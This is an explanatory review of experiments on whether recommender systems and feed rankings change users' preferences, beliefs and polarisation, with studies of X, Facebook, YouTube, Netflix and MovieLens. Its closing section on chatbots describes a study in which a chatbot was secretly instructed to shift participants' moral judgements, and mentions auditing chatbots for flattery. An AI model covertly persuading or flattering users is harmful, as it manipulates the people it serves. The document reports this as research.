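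The new rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Across the three sites combined, the change was not significant at the 5% level. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why the sites differed. The title's claim about engagement fits the result on X better than the result on Facebook, where use fell by about 7%.

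### Why the results differ

Two of these teams found that a ranking could change how people feel about their opponents, while Liu and colleagues and the Meta researchers found little or no effect. One explanation is that the teams changed different kinds of content. An outside expert told Science Media Centre Spain that changing the political leaning of what people see often does little, whereas reducing the animosity in it has a measurable effect.

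Most, but not all, of the evidence fits this. Meta's chronological feed made Facebook more civil without reducing polarisation, although the other changes it made might have cancelled out the benefit. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, adding news worked about as well as moving insults down the feed, even though adding news hid no posts.

The amount of exposure also differed. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political and told them to use X through the browser, where they spent an average of 44 minutes a day. Participants in the six-month study averaged about eight and a half minutes a day on all three sites, and the extension couldn't alter what they saw on their phones. Less daily exposure could explain the smaller effect.

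At those rates, participants would have spent about five hours with the altered feed during a week in the first study, and about 14 hours during a hundred days in the second. If effects simply grew with the number of hours, the second study should have found the larger effect, but it didn't. This is only a hint that what people have seen recently matters more than the total, because the rankings differed too.

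Which attitudes change may depend on what the posts are about. Liu and colleagues asked mainly about policy, but they also measured feelings about the parties and found no effect on them. When Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's algorithm, opinions about current news changed but feelings about the parties did not. Feelings about parties may therefore be no easier to change than opinions about policy.

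Some of the disagreement may not be real. Meta's experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.02 SD, and the combined effect of the five new rankings was 0.027 SD. Both results could be correct even if the two sets of changes were equally effective.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how long a change lasts. Stray and colleagues ran their final survey while the new rankings were still on, and Piccardi and colleagues ran theirs a day after the experiment ended, so neither study can separate the part of an effect that disappears with the ranking from the part that remains. Prosocial Ranking Challenge calls the effects of changing an algorithm "permanent", but the data show only that people were slightly less polarised while the new ranking was on. A company could leave such a ranking on indefinitely, but that is different from the effect lasting after the ranking is turned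 off.

### From a possible ranking to the one in use

An experiment with an invented ranking shows what rankings can do to people, but researchers must still infer what a real platform's ranking has done. That inference is easiest when the invented ranking exaggerates the real one and still has little effect. Liu and colleagues made their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's. If these barely changed opinions in one session, YouTube's milder recommendations probably wouldn't either, at least on the same issues.

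Positive results don't carry over so easily. The control groups on X saw the site's usual ranking, so Piccardi and colleagues could tell that the hostile posts in those feeds made people about two degrees cooler towards the other party than they would have been with most of those posts out of sight. But the posts might have appeared under any ranking.

Suppose Dana's algorithmic feed contains 17 hostile posts a day. If a chronological feed would also show her 17, the algorithm isn't responsible for their effect. If it would show her nine, the algorithm adds eight, about half of the 15 that the experiment hid. Assuming every post has the same effect, the algorithm would account for about 1.1 of the 2.11 degrees.

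Piccardi and colleagues think X probably amplifies hostile posts, because people engaged more with political posts than with others. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than milder ones, so an algorithm that promotes engaging posts might just show people more political posts of every kind. Finding out requires an audit that counts posts in both feeds. Morosini and colleagues audited X and found more toxic and polarising posts in the algorithmic feed, but language models controlled the audit's accounts, so the difference in a real person's feed could be larger or smaller.

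## How can a changed preference be told from a changed menu, belief or habit?

Experiments can show that a ranking changed what people watched, whom they followed or how they answered a survey, but any of these can change while people's preferences stay the same. The simplest alternative explanation is that the system offered them different things.

### The same clicks from two different tastes

Suppose Dana likes cooking videos and political commentary equally. When YouTube offers her one of each, she picks commentary half the time. When it offers three commentary videos and one cooking video, she picks commentary 75% of the time, though her taste hasn't changed.

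Another viewer, Ben, picks commentary 75% of the time from a menu with one video of each kind. He must like commentary more, and a standard choice model shows how much more. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the values he places on commentary and cooking, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of videos on offer, the chance of picking commentary is

$$P(A) = \frac{n_A e^{v_A}}{n_A e^{v_A} + n_B e^{v_B}}.$$

Dividing by the chance of picking cooking and taking logarithms gives

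$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \ln\frac{n_A}{n_B} + (v_A - v_B).$$

At 75%, the left-hand side is ln 3, or about 1.1. All of this comes from the menu for Dana and from taste for Ben. A log of clicks contains only the left-hand side, so we can't use it to tell the two cases apart.

If researchers also recorded what was on offer, they could subtract the menu term, but only by relying on the model. This is why Carroll and colleagues had to assume a rule for how people choose. The model here treats the four videos as four separate options, but someone might instead decide between commentary and cooking first, then pick a video. If she likes both topics equally, she will choose commentary half the time, however many commentary videos there are. If she later chooses it 75% of the time from the three-to-one menu, her taste has shifted by ln 3, but researchers using the model would find no shift.

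### Four changes that look alike

Suppose Dana watches twice as much commentary in December as she did in January. There are at least four possible explanations:

- *Menu*: YouTube offers her more commentary, or puts it higher on the page.
- *Belief*: she has found out that one of the presenters is funny. She always liked funny videos and didn't know that these were.
- *Habit or default*: she subscribed to a channel in March, and now she opens whatever it posts. The accounts that people followed in the X experiment are a default of this kind.
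- *Valuation*: she would choose commentary over cooking more often than before, even from the same videos and with the same knowledge of them.

Only the last of these four changes is a preference shift as defined here. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Restoring the old menu would immediately undo a menu change but might have no effect on a preference shift.

One change can also lead to another, so a study could find all four in the same person. A fuller menu gives Dana more information, which might persuade her to subscribe, and months of watching might then change what she values.

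### Five tests

To separate these explanations, researchers could assign people to different recommenders at random and then put both groups through the same tests.

1. *A fixed menu off the platform.* Both groups choose from the same list of, say, five commentary and five cooking videos, on a page that the recommender doesn't control.
2. *A delay.* The researchers put both groups back on the same system, wait a few weeks and repeat the test.
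3. *Unseen items.* The list contains only videos by presenters whom nobody in either group has come across.
4. *Equal information.* Everyone reads the same descriptions or watches the same samples before choosing.
5. *Endorsement.* The researchers ask people whether they are glad that their viewing has changed.

The table shows what should happen to a difference between the groups under each of the first four tests if just one thing had changed.

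| What changed | Fixed menu | Delay | Unseen items | Equal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Belief | Remains | Remains unless people forget | Remains if the belief is about the whole topic | Disappears |
| Habit or default | Mostly disappears | May fade | Mostly disappears | May remain |
| Valuation | Remains | Remains if the shift lasts | Remains if it covers the whole topic | Remains |

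No single column isolates valuation, so a researcher needs to combine several tests. Failing one test doesn't rule out a preference shift, because Dana could have come to prefer commentary in June and lost that preference by August.

The delay test is easy to get wrong if researchers keep measuring behaviour on the platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform raised engagement even after the campaign ended. The evidence suggested that the recommender learned from what people did during the campaign and changed the mix of categories in their feeds. A researcher who only counted clicks a month later could have mistaken this change in the menu for a lasting change in taste.

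*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) included a proper delay before its final measurement. The researchers recruited 110 people in southern Europe, most of whom neither knew nor liked electronic music, and gave each a high- or low-diversity mix of it every weekday for four weeks. Participants answered the same questionnaire about the genre four weeks before the mixes began, weekly while they were listening, and four weeks after the mixes stopped. The researchers conclude that diverse recommendations can make people more open to the genre, and that the effects on attitudes may be long-term. But everyone received recommendations, so the study compares one kind of mix with another and can't show what people would have thought of electronic music without any.

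A user's regret about a behaviour is more informative than their endorsement of it. If Dana watches an hour of commentary a night and wishes she didn't, that points to habit. If she says she is glad, we learn less, because a system that changed her tastes might also have changed her opinion of them. Epstein and colleagues did a related check by comparing what X users said they valued with what they engaged with.

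### Prominence on Netflix

Netflix has unusually good data on how the menu affects viewing. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the choices of about two million American subscribers over 35 days in early 2025. They used a choice model like the one above, with an extra term for being recommended:

$$\text{value of a title} = \text{taste} + \text{recommendation bonus} + \text{chance}.$$

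The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears on the homepage. Netflix adds random variation to its recommendations to learn from the results, and the researchers used this variation to separate the bonus from taste.

They then checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million people each. For five weeks, Netflix showed each group more of one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of some other titles. The researchers measured where the lost viewing went. If the titles that Netflix showed less often lost 100 viewings, and 30 of those went to a particular series, the "diversion ratio" for that series would be 0.3. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones.

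According to the model, recommending a title to an average subscriber roughly triples the chance that she watches it. If that chance starts small, tripling it requires a bonus of about ln 3. A good place on the homepage can therefore affect viewing as much as the whole difference in taste between Dana and Ben.

The model also compares people to whom Netflix recommends a title with average subscribers who don't get the recommendation. Of the difference in how often they watch it:

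- 51.3% exists because the first group was more likely to watch it anyway.
- 41.9% exists because they respond more strongly to the recommendation than other people would.
- 6.8% is the effect that the recommendation would have on anyone.

So about half of what might look like the recommender's influence is the pre-existing difference between users that makes simple comparisons misleading.

The model estimates each person's taste from everything she has watched before, so the estimate may partly reflect earlier recommendations, as in the YouTube studies.

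### Films people had not yet seen

To find out whether recommendations work by changing beliefs, researchers have to ask people what they expect. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues did this in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), using MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. Their main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films that the site expected her to like best and divided them at random into three sets of 250. The site could recommend films from only the first set. For films in the second set, it showed her the title and poster and asked how she expected to rate them, which drew her attention to them without recommending them. It neither recommended nor asked about films in the third set, which was the control group. The site also asked about films in the first set,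 so the researchers could see whether her expectations changed.

Among films that the researchers could compare most closely, users watched about 1.2% of those in the control set, 1.4% of those they had only been asked about and 3.2% of those in the recommended set. By this strict measure, meant to exclude films that users had seen earlier, drawing attention to a film by asking about it had little effect and recommending it had much more. When the researchers instead counted every film that a user rated during the study, the two effects were closer in size: attention added 1.1 percentage points and recommendation added another 1.3.

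Beliefs changed surprisingly little. On average, a recommendation didn't bring people's expectations closer to the site's prediction or make people more certain. It did have an effect when people were unsure, and the estimates imply that for someone as unsure as the survey allowed, it moved the expected rating about 0.055 stars closer to the prediction.

A change of 0.055 stars is too small to explain the extra viewing. In the same data, people were about one percentage point more likely to watch a film if they expected to like it by one star more. The change would therefore add about 0.06 percentage points, compared with the 1.8 points that recommendation added.

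Aridor and colleagues still think information is an important part of the explanation, and they point out that their test is conservative because anyone who was persuaded and watched the film before the next survey no longer had an expectation to report. Recommendations also made people more likely to open a film's details page, by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%. But the recommended films had the best position on the homepage, where users could see them on repeated visits, so prominence may explain some of the difference.

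The design can't detect a general change in taste. Suppose six months of recommendations gave Dana a love of westerns. All three of her sets would contain westerns, so she would watch more films from each, and the comparison between sets would cancel out the change. The experiment shows that a recommender can more than double the viewing of certain films without such a change, which is a good reason not to infer one from viewing alone.

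### A predicted rating on the screen

Asking people how much they liked something seems closer to measuring preference, but recommenders can also affect their answers. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) found this effect in three laboratory experiments.

In the first experiment, about 200 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Beforehand, some of them read a made-up rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them. People shown a prediction of 4.5 rated the episode 3.48 on average, those shown 1.5 rated it 2.78, and those shown no prediction rated it 3.22. The second experiment used real predictions from a working recommender, which the researchers raised by 1.5 points for some people and lowered by 1.5 points for others. The ratings of these two groups differed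 by about half a point.

Everyone in the first experiment watched the same episode, so the menu can't explain the result. The prediction also didn't need to change how people experienced the episode. Some participants saw the prediction only after watching, and it affected their ratings about as much, with averages of 3.43 and 2.88. They seem to have used the prediction when working out their own ratings.

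They may have treated it as evidence about the show. When Adomavicius and colleagues described the system as in an early stage of development, the gap between the high and low groups fell from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer significant. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is. The first experiment alone is weak support for this, since the groups had only about 30 people each and the two gaps differ by about 1.3 standard errors.

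The researchers collected the ratings immediately after the viewing and didn't ask viewers to choose between other sitcoms, so the experiments can't show that anyone came to value the show differently. They do show that a recommender can alter the data used to judge it. If Dana gives a sitcom 3.5 instead of 2.8 because the screen showed 4.5, the system's prediction looks more accurate than it was, and the higher rating trains the system to predict that she likes sitcoms. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), the same team found that showing predictions as graphics reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

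### What the political experiments measured

The outcomes in the political experiments pass some of the five tests. The table covers the first three.

| Outcome | Same options for everyone | Measured after a delay | Goes beyond the items shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos chosen on a copy of YouTube (Liu and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Opinions on the issue in those videos (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
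| Accounts followed on X (Gauthier and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Policy priorities and views on current news (Gauthier and colleagues) | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Warmth towards the other party (Piccardi and colleagues) | Yes | One day | Partly |
| Polarisation under five new rankings (Stray and colleagues) | Yes | No | Partly |

Survey questions pass the first test because everyone is asked the same ones, away from the feed. Questions about a whole party partly pass the third test, because people had seen posts by particular accounts but were asked about millions of strangers.

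Almost no study passes the delay test. Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to stay on their assigned feed until they had finished the last survey. A post about Ukraine that someone had recently seen could therefore have influenced their answer without having a lasting effect on their views.

None of these teams gave both groups the same information before the final questions, so changes in belief could explain much of what they found. X users' policy priorities come closest to a preference in the strict sense, because everyone ranked the same list of policy areas. Switching the algorithm on made these rankings more conservative by 0.11 SD (95% interval 0.02 to 0.20). But someone who has read that crime is rising may rank crime higher without caring more about safety.

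Opinions about the investigations into Donald Trump are even harder to classify. Participants could call them contrary to the rule of law or an attempt to stop his campaign, but both answers depend on beliefs about what the prosecutors were doing. Researchers could ask both groups to read the same summary of the cases before answering. If the gap between the groups closed, it was probably mostly due to a difference in information. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because one group might trust the summary less.

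The teams also didn't ask participants whether they endorsed the change. That would have been difficult, because participants can't tell which of their opinions would have been different with the other feed. Researchers could instead tell participants the average effect at the end and ask whether they would want it.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

All of this assumes that people have a preference to find. Many psychologists and behavioural economists think that people often construct their preferences when someone asks, using whatever is in front of them. Adomavicius and colleagues describe their results this way, with the displayed rating as an anchor for a "constructed preference". On this view, people had no exact opinion of the sitcom before they were asked, so 3.48 and 2.78 aren't distorted readings of one.

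Adomavicius and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. In one experiment, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as if they were a price, then said how much they would pay for various products. Students with higher digits offered more, but almost all of them offered more for a better wine than for an ordinary one, whatever their digits. If arbitrary numbers typically change what people offer but not how they rank the options, a question that makes people choose between two things should be more reliable than one that asks for a number.

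There is also evidence that people know something stable about their own tastes. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), a public record of how MovieLens members expected to rate films they said they hadn't seen. In the 551 cases where the member rated the film at least a day later, the correlation between expected and actual ratings was 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained.

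If people made up their ratings from scratch each time, their forecasts shouldn't predict those ratings this well. To check whether people had remembered a forecast and stuck to it, the researchers looked at members who had rated a film years earlier and then reported that they hadn't seen it. Their new forecasts correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, which the forecasts couldn't have influenced. The 551 cases leave out most of the 26,020 forecasts in the data, because people mainly rate films they have chosen to watch.

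The two sets of findings are compatible if an answer has several parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{stable taste} + \text{effect of how the question is asked} + \text{chance}.$$

If researchers randomly assign people to two recommenders and later ask both groups the same question in the same way, the middle term should be about the same in each group. It then cancels out when the groups are compared, even though its size is unknown. A displayed rating would distort the comparison if one group saw 4.5 and the other saw 1.5, but not if both groups saw the same number or none.

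This fails if the recommender has changed how easily people are swayed. Someone who has watched 100 commentary videos may have firmer opinions about commentary, and so be less swayed by hints in the question, than someone who has watched two. Researchers can check for this by asking the question in several ways, for example with and without a displayed rating, and seeing whether the difference between the groups stays the same.

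Even if the first term doesn't exist, as a strict believer in constructed preferences would say, the groups can still differ in what they would choose from a given list with given information, which is all that the definition of preference used here requires. But a result then applies only to the conditions of the test. If Dana's group picks more commentary from a list of ten videos, it might not do so from a list of fifty, so researchers would have to try both.

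## What do experiments on individual users miss?

If researchers switch Dana to a chronological feed and leave another user, Ben, on the algorithmic one, they still read posts by the same people, so comparing Dana with Ben can't reveal effects the algorithm has on both. The comparison can also miss large effects on a few people, and effects that take longer to develop than the study lasts.

### Posts that reach both groups

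Let $Y(a, b)$ be the number of hostile posts Dana sees in a day, where $a$ is her own feed and $b$ is everyone else's. Each is 1 for an algorithmic feed and 0 for a chronological one. The full effect of the algorithm has two parts:

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \underbrace{Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)}_{\text{effect of her own feed}} + \underbrace{Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)}_{\text{effect of everyone else's}}.$$

Suppose Dana sees 17 hostile posts a day with the algorithm and 12 without it, while everyone else still has it. If nobody had it, hostile posts would get less attention, people would write fewer of them, and she would see only 6. The full effect is therefore 11 posts a day, but an experiment on individuals would find a difference of only 5, because the other 6 appear in both groups' feeds.

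Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on persuasion overlooks how feed algorithms affect the supply of misinformation. In this account, ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply gradually changes for everyone. The article is a commentary, so the evidence for each step has to come from elsewhere.

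There is good evidence that people post more when they get more attention. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, analysed an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter showed some randomly chosen users' tweets to others more often, which brought them more likes, replies and retweets. Over the next two weeks, these users spent more time on the site and posted more. Each extra like, reply or retweet added about 8 seconds of use for the average person, but more than two minutes for the most responsive 1%. A small group could therefore account for much of a change in the supply of content. The experiment does not show that people post different things when they get more attention.

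Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, looked for a change in what newspapers write. The same article often has one headline in print and another online, and only the online headline has to compete in a feed. At most of the big American papers Shen studied, online headlines were more liberal and more negative than printed ones. After Facebook announced in July 2022 that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content, online headlines became closer to the printed ones in slant, but not in emotional tone. This comparison accounts for news events that affected both versions, but not for anything else that changed online headlines that summer. Using an economic model rather than data from the event itself, Shen also estimates that changes to the algorithm could remove about 90% of the extra slant.

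Google engineers detected a change in the supply of videos by dividing the videos as well as the users. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave each group of users on a large short-video platform its own share of the videos. One group's recommender reserved places for new and little-seen videos. Over three months, about 50% more of that group's videos became popular, by several measures. The gap widened over time, which the engineers attribute to creators in that group making more videos that found an audience. If the groups had shared one collection, both would have had access to those videos.

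In an experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026), people with an engagement-based feed did not post, like or share significantly differently from people with other feeds. This is some evidence against a change in supply, but the experiment tested whether reading a different feed changes what people post, whereas Clementson's argument is about the reward for posting.

An effect can also spread from users to their friends. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Facebook showed users a message that let them tell their friends they had voted. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw the message and another 280,000 through their friends. Similarly, someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that her friends found through the algorithm and reshared.

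### A recommender trained on everyone else

Companies usually test a new ranking on a small share of users. If 1 now stands for the new ranking and 0 for the old one, the test measures roughly $Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$, but the effect of launching the new ranking for everyone would be $Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$. Zheng and Zhao (2025) call the difference between the two "algorithm adaptation bias" in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*.

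Zheng and Zhao expect tests on individual users to favour the old ranking, because the new ranking model learns mostly from data that the old one produced, a video can't go viral among a handful of users, and creators have no reason to adapt yet. At Roblox, the gaming platform where they work, a new thumbnail design had no significant effect in tests but seemed to improve results after launch. They give no figures, and a before-and-after comparison can also pick up other changes, so this is weak evidence of how large the bias is.

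The same problem affects the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested. Their participants were a tiny fraction of the people on Facebook, X and Reddit, so nobody had a reason to write posts to suit the new rankings. If a whole platform rewarded compassion and reasoning, people might write more posts with those qualities, and polarisation might fall by more than the 0.027 SD in the experiment. People might also learn to fake those qualities.

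A recommender also learns from the people in an experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* studies this in a campaign on a Chinese short-video app in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week, the app made these videos more likely to appear in some users' feeds between 1 and 5 a.m. It stopped the boost for each user after one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

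The campaign backfired. Compared with the control group, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The researchers think that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, and that these people's response to the reminders corrected its estimate. It then started recommending more of what celebrity fans tend to watch, such as games, which went from 3.9% of recommendations to about 4.1%.

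The effect is surprisingly large, given that only 18.5% of the treated users saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole increase, people who saw one because of the campaign nearly doubled their late-night use after a video that usually lasted under 30 seconds. With 100,000 people in each group, the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the app in general.

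They also warn that the true effect could be larger, because the control group's recommendations came from a system that was learning from the treated users too.

### Rankings that change with each click

Researchers can study this kind of learning on a small scale by letting each participant's clicks change the list that the next participant sees. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues did this with 1,534 people in the United States.

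For each of four topics, such as vaccination, participants saw ten articles about the same event, two from each of five positions between the far left and the far right. They opened one and said whether they would like or share it. The researchers compared two ways of ordering the articles:

- *Shared list*: each click earned an article one point, and everyone saw the same order.
- *Personalised list*: a click followed by a like or share earned 101 points. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants each had a separate list, which only their own group's choices affected.

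There were three separate copies of each version for every topic, or 24 in all, and each received about 250 visits.

With personalised lists, left- and right-leaning participants clicked on the most extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often than with a shared list. In an earlier test, people with strong views liked or shared almost half the articles they opened, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else, which may explain the difference. The articles they chose therefore rose up the list, where more moderate people on the same side were more likely to click on them. For right-leaning participants, the most right-wing articles had an average position of 3.2 on the personalised list, compared with 7.7 on the shared one. An experiment with a fixed list for each person would have missed this effect, because no one's clicks would have changed what anyone else saw.

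The evidence is weaker than it would be from 1,534 independent participants. D'Ignazi and colleagues' significance tests treat every click as independent, but everyone using the same copy influenced the people who came later, so the comparison is effectively between 12 copies of each version. Clicks became more extreme on all four topics, which strengthens the evidence. But the experiment measured only consumption, and the new order alone could explain the change.

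### One person in a hundred

If a recommender shifts the preferences of 1% of its users by 1 standard deviation (SD) and doesn't affect the rest, the average moves by only 0.01 SD. On a platform with a billion users, that 1% is ten million people.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect (a power of 80%) at the 5% significance level. For an average effect of $d$ standard deviations, the number of people they need in each group is

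$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{0.01^2} \approx 157{,}000.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Asking people the same questions before the experiment reduces the number of people needed, because researchers can then allow for existing differences. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.9, about 30,000 people per group are enough.

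The feed experiments were smaller than that. The next table uses their standard errors, which already reflect such adjustments. Multiplying a standard error by 2.8 gives the smallest average effect that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Experiment | People in the comparison | Standard error (SD) | Smallest detectable effect (SD) | Share who would have to shift by 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
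| Chronological feed on Facebook (Guess and colleagues) | About 23,000 | At least 0.01 | At least 0.028 | At least 2.8% |
| Five new rankings combined (Stray and colleagues) | About 5,000 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 3.4% |
| Switching on X's algorithm (Gauthier and colleagues) | 1,206 | 0.043 | 0.12 | 12% |

Twitter's experiment on 4.9 million users was easily large enough, but it measured what people did on the site. Surveying that many people about their preferences would be much harder.

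Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by recruiting people who are more likely to be affected, as Chen and colleagues did when they included extra people with resentful views. If 10% of the people recruited would shift by 1 SD, the average effect would be 0.1 SD, and 1,570 people per group would be enough to detect it. But it is hard to know whom to recruit. Mummalaneni and colleagues found that the people who responded most to attention had older accounts and more followers but used Twitter less regularly. A large first experiment could identify traits like these, and a second could recruit people who have them.

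Another option is to measure a rare behaviour. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 3% of participants subscribed to an extremist YouTube channel. If a recommender raised that share to 4%, an experiment with about 5,300 people per group would probably detect it. But the experiment would miss anyone who became more sympathetic to a movement without subscribing to a channel.

### Effects slower than the study

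If a ranking shifted opinions by 0.005 SD a month, the total after three months would be 0.015 SD, which Meta's experiment would probably have missed. After ten years it would be 0.6 SD if the effect kept accumulating at that rate, though it might level off long before then, as may have happened on X within seven weeks.

A short study can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of smokers who quit for two weeks. The smokers become irritable and gain weight, so a researcher who studied only those two weeks might conclude that smoking was good for them.

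Pinterest found a reversal of this kind in its own data. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-term holdout, a group of users whom a company deliberately leaves out of a change. The holdout group saw only content that existed before the experiment began. The comparison group also saw new content, and engineers removed an equal amount of content at random so both groups had the same number of items to choose from. Showing people new, untested content reduced engagement at first, but over a longer period this loss was smaller than the gain from more people continuing to use the site.

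The same design could measure preferences if a company surveyed both groups every year. A long holdout wouldn't remove spillovers, because the holdout group would still share creators and friends with everyone else. It would also give the company more time to change the algorithm partway through, as Meta did in 2020.

### Randomising whole groups

Researchers can capture spillovers by giving the same ranking to a whole town, an online community or a cluster of people who mostly follow one another. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that companies have long tested their products this way, while Meta's studies with academics randomised individuals.

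The main cost is statistical power, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another. With $m$ people in each town and a share $\rho$ of the variation in opinions lying between towns, researchers need

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

times as many people as they would if they randomised individuals. With 200 towns of 1,000 users each and a $\rho$ of only 0.01, that factor is about 11. The 200,000 participants would provide about as much information as 18,000 individuals.

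Even a town may be too small to show a change in supply, because a national newspaper won't rewrite its headlines when only one town has a new ranking. Researchers would need to compare places with largely separate media, such as countries with different languages, and there are few of those.

Dividing the content, as Su and colleagues did, avoids the need for separate places. Pinterest's engineers rejected that design because it would have taken too many resources to apply across their search and recommendation systems, and because people who can see only a small part of a site's content don't use the site as they normally would.

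A company that intends to launch a new ranking anyway could draw lots to decide which countries get it first. Researchers could then compare early countries with late ones until the last country gets it. Without a random order, they would have to rule out other differences between the countries, as economists had to do for American colleges when they used Facebook's gradual, non-random spread across them to estimate its effect on mental health.

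Open platforms may allow experiments without a company's help. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains how outside researchers can change recommendations and moderation on Bluesky, a social network that lets other people build feeds. A community that agreed to take part could move to a new feed together, though its members might not resemble the users of Facebook or YouTube.

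### How large could the missing effects be?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect experiments on individuals to underestimate the effects of social media in general. A sceptic can reply that listing ways an experiment could miss an effect isn't evidence that the effect exists.

AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports an experiment that cut posts from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. The reduction had no measurable effect on beliefs, trust in the media or polarisation, even among people who had previously consumed the most misinformation. If those people were the most susceptible, this is some evidence against a large effect on a small group. But showing people fewer of these posts for three months can't undo any lasting effect the posts had already had.

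Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is evidence against large effects on the people who use these sites most. It is weaker evidence about effects on the supply of news, because a change in newspaper headlines could affect heavy and light users equally.

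Spillovers can also make an experiment *overestimate* an effect. When Twitter boosted some people's tweets, those people gained attention at others' expense. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that boosting everyone equally would leave the order of tweets unchanged, so the effect, though real for the people in the experiment, would disappear.

The voting experiment gives a rough idea of how much a strong spillover could add to a direct effect. Its total effect was 340,000 votes, or 5.7 times the direct effect. If the same ratio applied to opinions, a direct effect of 0.02 SD would become about 0.11 SD, close to what Gauthier and colleagues found when people switched on X's algorithm. But there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for opinions, and if the direct effect is zero, multiplying it still gives zero.

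Population-wide trends provide another check, because a large effect on everyone should eventually appear in them. The share of far-right viewers in the Nielsen records was stable, which is some evidence against such an effect on YouTube, unless something else was reducing that share at about the same rate. A hidden effect on people who were already watching is harder to rule out from these records, because far-right viewing time grew.

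## Can the same methods test chatbots?

Dana and Ben read many of the same posts, but each talks to a chatbot alone. Having separate conversations solves one problem with feed experiments but creates several others.

### When the system writes the content

A recommender selects from videos that other people have made, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so an auditor has no slate of videos to record and no channels to label. To check a chatbot for flattery, the auditor has to score the text of its replies, usually with another language model.

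Researchers also can't copy a conversation the way counterfactual bots copy a viewing history. Dana's tenth message to a chatbot responds to its ninth reply, so the message may make no sense in a conversation with another chatbot that gave a different reply.

The conversations are also private, so a browsing panel can record that Dana opened ChatGPT but not what she discussed. But her conversations don't appear in Ben's feed, so an experiment on individuals should miss less than it would on social media. It could still miss some effects. For example, if Dana stops calling her brother because she confides in a chatbot, he may start using one too.

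The main advantage of testing chatbots is that researchers can randomise their behaviour without a company's cooperation. They can pay for access to a commercial model and give it hidden instructions, or download an open model and alter it directly. Several teams have done this in experiments that measured people's judgements, their stated values, or whether they would rather turn to an AI or a person.

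### Moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated eight situations from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at the job. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the situation again. For four of the situations, the chatbot had secret instructions to change their minds. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

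Both kinds of persuasion worked. Among the 26 people who gave some low ratings and completed the follow-up, arguments for strictness raised the average rating from 3.2 to 4.4, and the average was 4.7 at the follow-up 14 to 16 days later. Among all 47 people who returned, arguments for leniency lowered the average from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 at the follow-up. The average for situations that participants hadn't discussed stayed about the same.

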